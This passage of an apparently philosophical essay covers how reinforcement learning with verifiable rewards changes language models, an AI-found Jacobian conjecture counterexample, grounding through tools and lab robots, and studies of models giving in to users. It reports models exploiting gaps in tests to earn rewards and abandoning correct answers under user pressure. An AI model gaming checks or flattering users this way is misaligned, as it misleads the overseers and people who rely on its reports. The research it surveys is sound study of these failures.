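With one attempt per problem, models trained with verifiable rewards did better than their base models, the versions before this training. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised a model's first-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but reduced the share it could solve in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and can make it lose some of the rarer ones.

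One objection is that base models may reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a solution only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by another language model. By that measure, the training helped at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But Yue and colleagues had read a base model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved on one test, and found sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible, so lucky answers can explain only part of their result.

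A better explanation is that the training can reward only what the model already tries. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika et al., 2026) tested this with small models and a puzzle. A key usually opens a chest, but if it fails repeatedly, the player should switch to a hammer. The researchers wrote all the games the models learned from, so they could control how often those games showed the switch. When it appeared in one in 23 relevant decisions, most models that made their attempts in small groups learned to switch. When it appeared in at most one in 232, none of 90 training runs taught it, and the models became even less likely to switch.

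But with four or eight times as much training at the 1-in-232 level, the models learned the switch in 15 of 20 runs. The skill had seemed beyond the training's reach because it had succeeded too rarely. The chance of learning it depended on the expected number of groups of attempts that included a winning use of the hammer, and reached even odds at about 35 such groups.

Partial credit can help when a model never succeeds. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for a family of puzzles that a small model couldn't solve in 128 attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing. They then rewarded it for each test its programs passed, and later returned to all-or-nothing rewards. The model almost never succeeded for about 450 more training steps, then suddenly began to, and eventually solved every puzzle in the test set.

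Another remedy is to show the model a few examples. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models a few of a teacher's worked solutions to problems at the edge of the models' ability. The share of problems they could solve in 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model never got a chain of five text operations right, and so never earned a reward, until it had trained briefly on examples, only 77% of which were correct. Researchers disagree about whether such examples are necessary. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that models couldn't learn to combine skills without them, and noted that this conflicts with a 2025 experiment in which models learned to do so without examples.

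In practice, such gains seem uncommon among openly released models. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 of them with the models they started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing before the length limit and from being right more often on problems that the earlier model sometimes solved. Problems that the earlier model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test.

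The change training makes within a solution can also be small. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever their top choices differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens recovered 90.5% of the benefit of training. Making the base model begin with "Alright" alone recovered 35%. The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning, but often made a wrong choice along the way.

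On balance, training with verifiable rewards mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, though it can add new ones when the model gets enough successes or partial successes to learn from. This dispute is about dependence of origin. Suppose a base model produces one right answer and 127 wrong ones in 128 attempts. Pass@k counts this as a success because a verifier picks out the right one. Someone who wrote down every number from 1 to 1,000 would have written the answers to many sums without knowing any of those answers. Yue and colleagues may be right that pretraining supplied the ability, but that wouldn't mean it supplied the support for the answer.

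### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In 2026, models proved several results that no person had proved, so an automatic check can do more than select among answers people had already established. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is the easiest of these results to check.

The conjecture concerns maps that move points around using polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication. An example in two dimensions is

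(x, y) → (x + y², y)

One polynomial map adds the square of a point's second coordinate to its first. Another polynomial map undoes this by subtracting the square. The Jacobian determinant is a number calculated from a map's rates of change at a point. If it isn't zero, the map doesn't merge points very close to that point. In this example, the determinant is 1 everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture is that whenever a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it.

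Ott-Heinrich Keller stated the conjecture for any number of dimensions in 1939. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* (2026) recounts that several mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, published or announced proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's language model Claude Fable 5. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem. The map sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

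(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Checking it takes two calculations. One shows that the map sends three different points to the same place:

- (0, 0, −1/4)
- (1, −3/2, 13/2)
- (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

For the second of these points, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, so the first coordinate of the result is

(−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

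The other two coordinates are zero. The remaining points also go to (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can check by hand. The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points.

The other calculation shows that the determinant of nine rates of change, arranged in three rows, is −2 everywhere. Where x and y are both zero, the rows are (0, 0, 1), (3z, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), so the determinant is −2 for any z. At other points the algebra is longer, but every term containing x, y or z still cancels.

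In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. The determinant of such a map could have about 1,300 non-constant terms, all of which must vanish. A general polynomial of the same degree has 120 coefficients to adjust, so three of them have only 360.

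Tao also rewrote a geometric explanation that others had found after the announcement. It starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A cubic with three different linear factors, P, Q and R, can be written as P times QR, Q times PR or R times PQ, so three inputs give the same output. A suitable three-dimensional slice of this multiplication is the counterexample. Tao still had no completely satisfying geometric reason why that slice works.

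In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample in Isabelle and extended it to every higher dimension. The two-dimensional conjecture remains open.

The model could hardly have copied the answer. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), the mathematician John D. Cook reported that a few days after the announcement he asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open. The test that Floridi and colleagues proposed would have classified the counterexample as a hallucination, at least if their human list contains only established results. The answer added no Shannon information, because the definitions already determined it, but nobody had worked it out in 87 years.

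Other results from 2026 needed long proofs rather than a short formula. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, for a given number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

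In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The proofs show that, as tables grow, the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial, while the number needed for the determinant does not. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs have Lean versions.

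### What people still supplied

People contributed a great deal to all of these results, but in different ways.

| | Concepts and methods | Choice of problem | Standard of correctness | Evidence for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The network and the search method | Chess, shogi and Go | The rules of the games | Games it played against itself |
| Absolute Zero | The pretraining text | Three types of programming task | The Python language | What the programs did when they ran |
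| Jacobian counterexample | The pretraining text, including its mathematics | Keller's conjecture, which Mathew suggested | Axioms and definitions | A calculation |

Where the concepts and methods came from is a separate question from what supports the result, as it is for human mathematicians. Choosing a problem doesn't support any particular answer to it. Mathew's suggestion gave Alpöge and the model a reason to look at the conjecture, but no reason to think it was false.

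Dependence of standard is more important, because somebody has to translate the conjecture into a formal language. Ramos and colleagues' definition requires the determinant to be a nonzero constant. If they had left out "nonzero", Isabelle would have accepted a map that sends every point to the origin as a counterexample. A checker establishes that a proof proves the formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement means what they intended. This is easy for the Jacobian conjecture but can be much harder for a statement that relies on hundreds of earlier definitions.

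Relying on a checker can also mean relying on people, since most people who use Isabelle or Lean haven't examined the code and trust the programmers who did. But this is testimony that the checker works, not that the Jacobian conjecture is false. Nobody has to rely on that testimony for the Jacobian counterexample, because a patient reader can do both calculations by hand. For a long proof, an undetected error is less likely if the checker and mathematicians who have read the argument agree.

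Formal proofs can even remove some of the testimony that ordinary mathematics relies on. A published proof often cites earlier theorems, and few readers check them all. In Lean, each cited theorem must also have a formal proof or be explicitly added as an assumption.

So no part of the evidence for the Jacobian counterexample has to rest on anyone's word. The claim depends on people for its origin and for the standard it is judged by, but not for its evidence. This refutes the view that a language model's output can be supported only by what people have already established.

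### Whether the model or the checker has the warrant

It is less clear that the model itself knew the conjecture was false. If Claude Fable only proposed a promising formula, the check supplied most of the justification. If it calculated the determinant and compared the three points before answering, it had the same evidence as a mathematician who does this on paper. Alpöge's prompts and the model's output were not public in July, as Monash Lens noted.

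The checker probably does not count as a knower. Isabelle reliably distinguishes valid proofs from invalid ones, much as Armstrong's thermometer reliably indicates the temperature, but it would never have found the map. A reliabilist could attribute the knowledge to the model and checker together, since a process in which the model proposes answers and the checker rejects the bad ones very rarely accepts a falsehood. Cabitza and Colombo also attribute warrant to the whole practice, but the evidence in their medical example came from the experts who wrote the guideline, while here it comes from the calculation.

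Training can give the model some of this reliability. After a checker has rewarded thousands of valid proofs, the model may produce valid ones more often even without the checker. Coelho Mollo and Millière's selection argument relied on raters who looked up the facts, and a proof checker can take their place. A reliabilist could then count the model's unchecked answers as warranted, at least on problems similar to those in its training.

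An internalist wants reasons, and a proof is an unusually good one because it supports its conclusion however the model found it. But a proof can show that something is true without explaining why. Mathew told Fortune (2026) that current models tend to give mathematicians the "how" without the "why". Hila would require the "why" for reflective knowledge, and in this case people such as Tao supplied it.

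Cook's conversation points to another limit. Even if Claude knew that the conjecture was false while working with Alpöge, it denied it when Cook asked. A mathematician who made the same discovery would normally remember it the following week.

### Subjects without a verifier

A proof checker makes very few mistakes, but many other verifiers are less strict. Suppose a model's programs are correct 1% of the time, and a set of tests passes every correct program but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 correct programs and 99 wrong ones pass, so a program that passes is about as likely to be wrong as right. Training can make this worse because it rewards any program that passes, and the model may learn to exploit gaps in the tests.

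Subjects such as history have no equivalent of a proof checker. Developers can use another language model to mark a model's answers, but the marking model learned what a good answer looks like mostly from people, so its marks are closer to a human rater's opinion than to the result of running a program.

Skills learned with a verifier carry over to some other subjects. The model in *Absolute Zero* practised on programs and improved at mathematics. The models Yang compared had trained mainly on mathematics, and most also became somewhat more reliable at physics problems. But a typical physics problem states the masses and distances, and the solver reasons from them using known laws. Better reasoning helps a model draw conclusions from facts it already has, which is different from finding out whether those facts are true.

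Python can't check whether Paris is the capital of France. A program that stores "Lyon" as the capital will print "Lyon", and a model that predicts this output will earn its reward. Similarly, a proof checker could confirm that a certain pattern of magnetism in the sea floor follows from the theory that the continents move, but somebody or something has to measure the sea floor to find out whether it has that pattern.

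## Whether tools, instruments and robots put a model in contact with the world

Floridi and colleagues class everything that reaches a language model through a tool, camera or sensor as content. That would include measurements of the sea floor sent straight to the model by a magnetometer towed behind a ship. On their view, a person sees snow, but a model with a camera only processes a file that represents snow. They therefore hold that tools give a model more to consult without bringing it any closer to the world, and that repeating ungrounded steps never yields grounding.

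The last claim is true of steps that really are ungrounded, as in Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys extra copies of a newspaper to check whether its story is true. But the dispute is over whether reading a magnetometer is an ungrounded step, and the framework doesn't settle that. Floridi and colleagues define content as meaningful text that people have written, and nobody wrote the measurements. They also say that a system would partly solve the grounding problem if it developed its own causal-informational connections to the world, even limited ones. A magnetometer looks like a limited connection, but they reject it because, like every other sensor, it supplies representations rather than experience.

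### Nerve signals and sensor readings

When a person looks at snow, the brain also receives only signals. Light causes chemical changes in the retina, and nerve cells send signals along the optic nerve. In a comment on the 2026 post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Wojciech Kryszak asks how voltages and chemicals inside a skull acquire meaning. The answer might also apply to the numbers inside a machine.

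Signals in the brain differ from those in a digital computer. According to *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025), nerve cells mostly communicate in spikes, which either happen or don't, rather like a computer's ones and zeros. But spikes have no fixed time slots, and the brain relies on how often and exactly when they occur. This difference seems unlikely to matter for contact with the world, since mercury and digital thermometers both show the temperature, though only the mercury one is analogue.

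Floridi and colleagues would presumably answer that nerve signals give rise to conscious experience. But evidence doesn't seem to require experience of the thing measured. A nurse who reads 39.2 °C on a digital thermometer experiences a display with three digits, and the reading supports a diagnosis of fever because the display would probably have shown something else if the patient had been well. Similarly, some people with blindsight, caused by damage to the visual cortex, insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can point to a light there much more accurately than chance. Philosophers can argue about whether these people know where the light is, but an experimenter could certainly use their pointing as evidence. Experience may matter more for meaning, since someone who had never felt heat might not fully understand the word "hot".

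Being able to choose what to measure makes a bigger difference to the evidence. A nurse who doubts a thermometer reading can take it again or use another thermometer. A model that receives only the number 39.2 can't easily tell a fever from a broken thermometer. But developers can reduce this difference by letting the model ask for a second reading.

A third possible difference is that people have something at stake and models don't. A nurse who misses a fever may lose a job, which gives the nurse a motive to check. But the thermometer reading would be just as good evidence if the nurse had nothing to lose.

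### A thermometer and a summary

Suppose a language model controls a greenhouse's heating and has to decide at midnight whether to turn it on. It calls a tool, which returns "−1 °C". The tool might read a thermometer in the greenhouse, or it might pass the question to a second language model, which estimates the temperature from only the date and the town. The first model receives the same text in either case, labelled as a tool result.

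Suppose also that there is frost inside on 10% of such nights, and that the thermometer shows a temperature below zero on 98% of frosty nights and 1% of the others. After the reading, the probability of frost is

(0.1 × 0.98) / (0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 92%

The second model would have written the same summary whether or not there was frost tonight. If the probability of its writing "−1 °C" is q, the calculation becomes

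0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9q) = 10%

The summary has told the first model nothing about tonight that it couldn't have worked out from the date and the town.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, explain the difference by defining the warrant for a proposition P as a pair:

warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩

O is the set of observations that support P, and I is the set of inference rules that lead from them to P. A step adds warrant only if it adds a new observation or a new rule independently shown to be correct, such as a mathematical derivation. The thermometer adds an observation. The second model's summary adds neither, so replacing that model with a better one wouldn't help. Romanchuk and Bondar call it "semantic laundering" when a system treats a weakly supported claim as strongly supported just because it came through a trusted interface. This differs from hallucination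 because the claim may be true. If there was frost in the second greenhouse, the model's belief would be true by luck, like the belief of the driver who looks at the one real barn.

They also offer a theorem, which has three assumptions:

- The system treats its own outputs and those of its tools as the same kind of proposition.
- It accepts every tool result as an observation.
- Propositions that a language model generated can affect whether the system asserts a claim, qualifies it or declines to answer.

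They conclude that circular justification is inevitable under these assumptions. As a remedy, they propose labeling each tool. An "observer", such as a sensor, reports the state of the world. A "computation", such as sorting, transforms observations by fixed steps. A "generator", such as a language model, produces new propositions, which the system must not count as observations.

The proof shows only that one model's claim can affect the standing of another claim produced by the same kind of process. The same thing happens whenever a second doctor confirms a first doctor's diagnosis, which is circular only if the second doctor is relying on the first. If the second model had read tonight's weather forecast, its summary would have added testimony, which is real support, though not observation.

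The labels are also too coarse. They should depend on where the information came from, and the type of tool is only a rough guide to that. Romanchuk and Bondar, for example, class a database query as an observer, but a clerk may have typed in the entries from memory.

Their distinction still exposes a weakness in the argument of Floridi and colleagues. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that all access to the world is mediated by the senses, instruments or formal procedures. If so, the problem with the summary can't be that it is mediated. Floridi and colleagues classify both tool results as content, and so miss the difference between them that determines whether the tomatoes survive.

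### How a model links words to a scene

A model can't use a thermometer reading unless it can connect the reading with the right words. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, studied how such connections form. They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what was happening. Each word had one code in the notes and an unrelated code in speech, so a model began training with no link between "book" in a note and "book" in speech.

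In a typical test, the note said that a child had asked for a new book, and the child then said "I love this …". The researchers measured how much more likely the model thought "book" was after this note than after one that mentioned, say, a toy:

G = average of log [P(word | matching scene) / P(word | different scene)]

They did this for 100 common nouns, using ten contexts for each noun and the other 99 nouns as mismatches. If the scene made no difference, G would be zero. G rose steadily during training in transformers and in a newer type of network called Mamba-2, but hardly at all in an older type called an LSTM. At first, G was highest for the words that most often appeared in both notes and speech. That relationship later weakened while G kept rising, so the models had learned more than which words occur together.

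The researchers then looked for the parts of the transformer responsible. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. After 20,000 training steps, about seven heads carried information from the scene word to the position where the model had to predict the spoken word. Switching them off raised the model's average surprisal for the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62, roughly halving the probability it gave that word. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads made almost no difference (4.76).

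The effect was similar but smaller when photographs replaced the notes. The researchers used an image generator to replace the object in the picture and create a mismatch. By the end of training, switching off the relevant heads raised the surprise from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. The researchers also found heads with the same pattern in LLaVA, a full-sized model that accepts images, but they haven't yet tested systematically what those heads do.

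Floridi and colleagues reply that the model has only linked one set of representations to another. They are clearly right about the transcripts, because a person wrote the notes. Wu and colleagues themselves say this version of the experiment is naturally seen as a study of how symbols become connected to one another. The photographs are a harder case because a camera recorded what was in front of it, although people still chose what to photograph. The experiment shows that ordinary training can build a mechanism that lets a scene determine which word comes next. The same mechanism could work on a live picture, but the experiment doesn't show that a model is in contact with anything.

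### Robots trained on perception and action together

In the robot system SayCan, the language model learned nothing from the robot's movements. Newer "vision-language-action" models learn from pictures, instructions, and a robot's joint positions and movements together. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who cite Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series as examples, argue that training preserves at least some of these models' internal states because they help the robot act successfully. That would meet their conditions for reference without a human writer mediating between the model and the world.

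A robot can't pack car parts into boxes using only descriptions of packing. It needs its camera to locate each part, because no text records where the parts are.

But a robot that packs parts successfully hasn't necessarily learned from its own actions. Developers often train robot models on recordings of robots that people steer by remote control. The model learns to match the operator's movements, much as a language model learns in pretraining to match an author's words. A model that also learned from whether the part reached the box would fit Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument better.

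If this robot looks inside a box and reports that the box is empty, the evidence for its report comes from the box. This is true even if the robot processes sensor data statistically and has no experience, as Floridi and colleagues would say.

### Experiments that changed a model's conclusions

Laboratories offer a clearer test, because researchers can record what a model concluded before and after each result. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) connected a preview version of Google's Gemini 4 Argon to a pipetting robot and had the model work with food colouring and water.

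In one experiment, the robot's eight pipette tips should all have delivered the same amount of green dye, but the eighth seemed to deliver about 28% less than the others. A faulty tip could have explained this, but the eighth was also the only tip the model hadn't used to stir the dye, because the trough was too short for all eight. The model designed a test in which tips 2 to 8 did the stirring and tip 1 stayed dry. This time tip 1 appeared to deliver 29% less, and tip 8 was normal. The eighth tip had therefore delivered the right amount in the first run, and the other seven had delivered too much because stirring left extra dye on their inner walls. The model found this cause itself, though a person had decided which problems were worth solving.

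The model didn't always manage this. When an earlier series of dilutions came out wrong, it attributed the error to poor mixing. A human operator watched the video and saw that the pipette tips were pressing against the bottom of the wells.

In the last experiment, the model worked without supervision. It had to use an overhead camera to identify four mixtures, each made from two of four dyes. This is difficult because the camera records only three colours, and some pairs of dyes look nearly the same in its images.

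| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the task, equipment, budget and scoring rule | Google's researchers |
| Preparing the unknown mixtures | An automated program |
| Designing the tests and interpreting the results | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Moving the liquids | The pipetting robot |
| Recording the colours | The camera |
| Measuring the true mixtures for the score | A separate instrument whose results the model never saw |
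| Writing down lessons for the next run | Gemini 4 Argon |

A perfect score was zero. In the first run, the model's score worsened from 247 to 307 over four rounds of tests because it added concentrated dye that overloaded the camera's red channel. It worked out the cause from inconsistencies in its own measurements and recorded safe limits. In a second run, on a new challenge, the model started with these notes but no information about the new mixtures, and scored 137 after one round. It then diluted its leading candidates step by step and compared how their colours changed. This showed that it had misjudged the mixture of red and green, and its score improved to 58.

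Another run also began with notes from a predecessor but had to plan all its tests in advance. It scored 162, slightly worse than its predecessor's 142. The second challenge was therefore probably not just easier, and seeing results partway through seems to explain the difference between the runs. Although there were only a few runs, they are good evidence that measurements changed the model's conclusions, and the model could not have learned what was in the wells from any text.

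Similar corrections have occurred in real biology experiments. The journalist 张梦然 (2026), in *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来*, describes a Google test with the protein myoglobin in which the system seemed to have found a better molecule. Control experiments showed that the molecule didn't recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Scientists still reviewed the sequences, checked the plans and supervised the robot.

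Larger projects have produced new results. R&D World reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory ran 36,000 experiments on making proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments and analysed the data, while the machines did the physical work. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the cost per gram fell 40% below the previous best. *Robin* (2025) shows more clearly what reading and measuring each contribute. The Robin system drew on published research to propose a class of drugs for dry macular degeneration, a form of blindness, but only laboratory tests showed that ripasudil had the strongest effect on the cells of the compounds tried.

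Interpreting results remains a weak point. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the researchers behind A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, had to revise their claims about which materials were new and what the syntheses had produced. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that evidence of AI systems going from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal.

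Models also need to choose what to measure. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave models the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to the moment of a decision and asked what to do next. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the marking criteria. The models interpreted earlier experiments well, and often showed that they had the relevant knowledge when given a one-sentence hint. But the criteria were based on what the laboratory had decided, so a model would have lost marks for proposing a different but equally good experiment.

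### Which part of the system knows

Suppose someone secretly replaces the greenhouse thermometer with a device that displays random numbers. The model's weights and reasoning stay the same, but its claims about tonight's temperature lose their support. The weights alone therefore can't know that there is frost. The thermometer probably doesn't know it either, since it can't use its reading for anything.

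When a nurse reads a thermometer, people usually say that the nurse knows the patient has a fever, not that the nurse and thermometer together know it. By the same reasoning, the best candidate for the knower in the greenhouse is the model together with its current context, meaning the text and readings it is working from, though one could also say that the whole system knows. The model and its context together contain the reading and can draw conclusions from it. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a similar question about representation. They ask whether it belongs to the base model, the temporary state of the whole system, a planning component or the loop of tool use over time, and suggest that different components may acquire content in different ways.

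Memory makes the boundary less clear. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. They argue that he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. A model's stored notes could play the same part if it reliably consulted them. But the Google laboratory's software works with any model, so developers could replace Gemini and keep the notes. If the new model used them successfully, it would be odd to say that Gemini still knew how to avoid overloading the camera and its replacement didn't.

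Sutton objects that a finished language model doesn't learn from what happens to it, because its weights stay fixed. But in the dye experiments, the lessons were stored as notes in ordinary language and formulas, and *LabEvolver* (2026) describes another laboratory agent that accumulates physical experience without retraining. Where a lesson is stored makes little difference to how well the evidence supports it, just as a chemist who writes down that a certain pipette drips has the same evidence as one who remembers it.

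The second dye run also relied on testimony, because its notes, including the warning about the camera, came from an earlier run. A strict reading of Romanchuk and Bondar's labels would class the warning as a generator's output, like the greenhouse summary. But the warning had good support, because the earlier run had based it on measurements, and the later run could have tested it again. If the earlier run had mistaken the effect of an air bubble for a general rule, later runs would have kept the mistake until one of them checked.

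Changing the weights does have practical advantages. A weight change affects every later conversation, while notes help only a model that can find them. Some skills may also be impossible to write down. A robot could record that an egg needs a gentle grip, but its sense of how hard to squeeze probably has to be in its weights, just as people can't learn to ride a bicycle from notes alone.

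## Whether a model can be held to what it says

If a model used in a laboratory writes a wrong rule in its notes, the rule can cause errors in every later run that reads them. Somebody has to notice the mistake, and the model has to discard the rule and any conclusions it drew from it. If the mistake cost money, somebody also has to cover the loss.

In Brandom's theory, a speaker who asserts something is obliged to defend or withdraw it. Philosophers dispute whether a model could have such an obligation, but researchers can test how a model behaves when someone challenges it. They can check whether it keeps to its claims when nothing has changed, withdraws them only for good reasons, gives the reasons that produced its answer, and expresses doubt when it should.

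### Losing one reason and keeping another

Ana withdrew her storm forecast because the red sky was her only evidence. If the radio had also predicted a storm, she could have given up her argument from the sky and kept the forecast.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether models can reconsider an answer after a fact behind it is withdrawn. They told a model to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, A scored 7, B scored 9 and C scored 5, and B had priority. After the model answered, the researchers withdrew B's priority and asked again. B was still the right choice because it had the highest score. In other cases, another candidate had the highest score, so the right answer changed.

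All ten models answered the first question correctly every time. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% when it should have stayed the same. They often abandoned a conclusion that still held because one reason for it had been withdrawn. Writing a short explanation before answering raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems that the models found harder from the start, the gap was similar, with scores of 81.3% and 30.9%.

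Telling the models to look again at the remaining evidence helped by only about three percentage points on average. Further training on such cases helped much more, but mainly on the kind of problem used in that training. The models were openly available and had at most 32 billion weights, so the figures may not apply to the best models of late 2026.

Small models are too ready to drop a conclusion when a user removes one of its supports, but they are also too slow to drop a false one without prompting. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examines wrong answers from three models whose replies to separate questions indicated that they knew better. The best of them withdrew about a quarter of these answers on one set of questions, and the worst withdrew 1.5% on another. When the models did withdraw an answer, it was usually wrong.

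### Giving in to a user who insists

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when the user asked "Are you sure?", a question that contains no evidence. They changed 15% to 34% when the user asserted something false.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested what makes models give in to a user. The researchers put 200 questions to eight recent models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. After the model's first answer, a scripted user pushed a particular answer three times, more directly each time. When the question had a known answer, the user pushed a wrong one. Some versions added a fallacy or an emotional appeal. Two other language models graded the replies and agreed with three human graders on 118 of 120 test cases.

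| Type of question | Conversations in which the model ended up agreeing with the user |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where refuting the user takes at least four clues | 29.7% |
| Quantities that nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Disputed policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The figures leave out conversations in which the model agreed at the start. The last row is the least worrying, because a personal choice may have no right answer for the model to abandon. How the user pushed made little difference, though fallacies and emotional appeals worked slightly less well than plain repetition.

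The harder puzzles are more informative. Yang and colleagues used each model's first answers in other conversations to determine which of these puzzles it could solve. Models conceded in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could solve and 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't. When two of the models repeated the test with maximum reasoning, their concession rates on the harder puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

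Only the 3.5% are cases where a model abandoned an answer it could have defended. In the rest, the model is more like a weak student going along with a confident classmate. That is still a failure of accountability, because a model that can't solve the puzzle should say so instead of endorsing someone else's answer.

Newer models seem to give in less often. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports how 38 models responded in scenes such as one where a user who claims to teach mathematics insists that 5 × 9 = 54. The oldest third gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for those released since mid-2025. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), which uses the same kind of scene, points out that its authors decided which positions a model should keep, and that giving in could sometimes be reasonable.

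In *SPINE* (2026), every model gave in more often as conversations grew longer. The paper suggests that this happens because training penalises a model for endorsing a stereotype, but nothing comparable teaches it to keep to a correct fact when a user keeps disputing it. If so, developers could add such training.

Some published rates of models abandoning their answers under pressure are probably too high. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested five wordings of each kind of pressure. Models appeared to abandon their answers 0.9% of the time with one wording and 25% to 30% of the time with three others. Many of the extra cases weren't withdrawals. For example, the model replied that it had no friends when a user wrote that its friends disagreed with it.

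### Keeping a person's belief apart from the facts

Ben could keep score of Ana's claims only because he could separate what she believed from what was true. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models on this ability. In a typical question, the user writes "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis" and asks the model whether the user believes it. The answer is yes, whether or not the claim is true. The models got 92.1% of these questions right when the belief was true but only 54.4% when it was false. They often corrected the user instead of answering.

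The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covered 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and that of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. According to Nature Asia's press release of the same title (2025), models from GPT-4o onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, only slightly better than the 38.6% for older models. But when the belief belonged to a third person ("Mary believes that…"), the drop for newer models was only 1.6%. These models could evidently separate a false belief from the facts, so something about the first-person question caused the errors.

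Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested ten openly available models on 18 phrases such as "I believe". The gap in accuracy between true and false beliefs was 28 percentage points for "I believe" and 50 for "I vaguely remember", and it reversed for "I seriously doubt". In a sample of the models' written reasoning about false claims, models were right 25.1% of the time when they checked the facts and 75.8% when they didn't. Telling the models not to check the facts raised their accuracy on false beliefs from 48.3% to 80.7% for "I believe" and similar phrases.

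The models had mostly been answering whether the claim was true. This is a fault in a scorekeeper, but a single sentence corrects much of it, so it is weak evidence that models can't tell belief from fact. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

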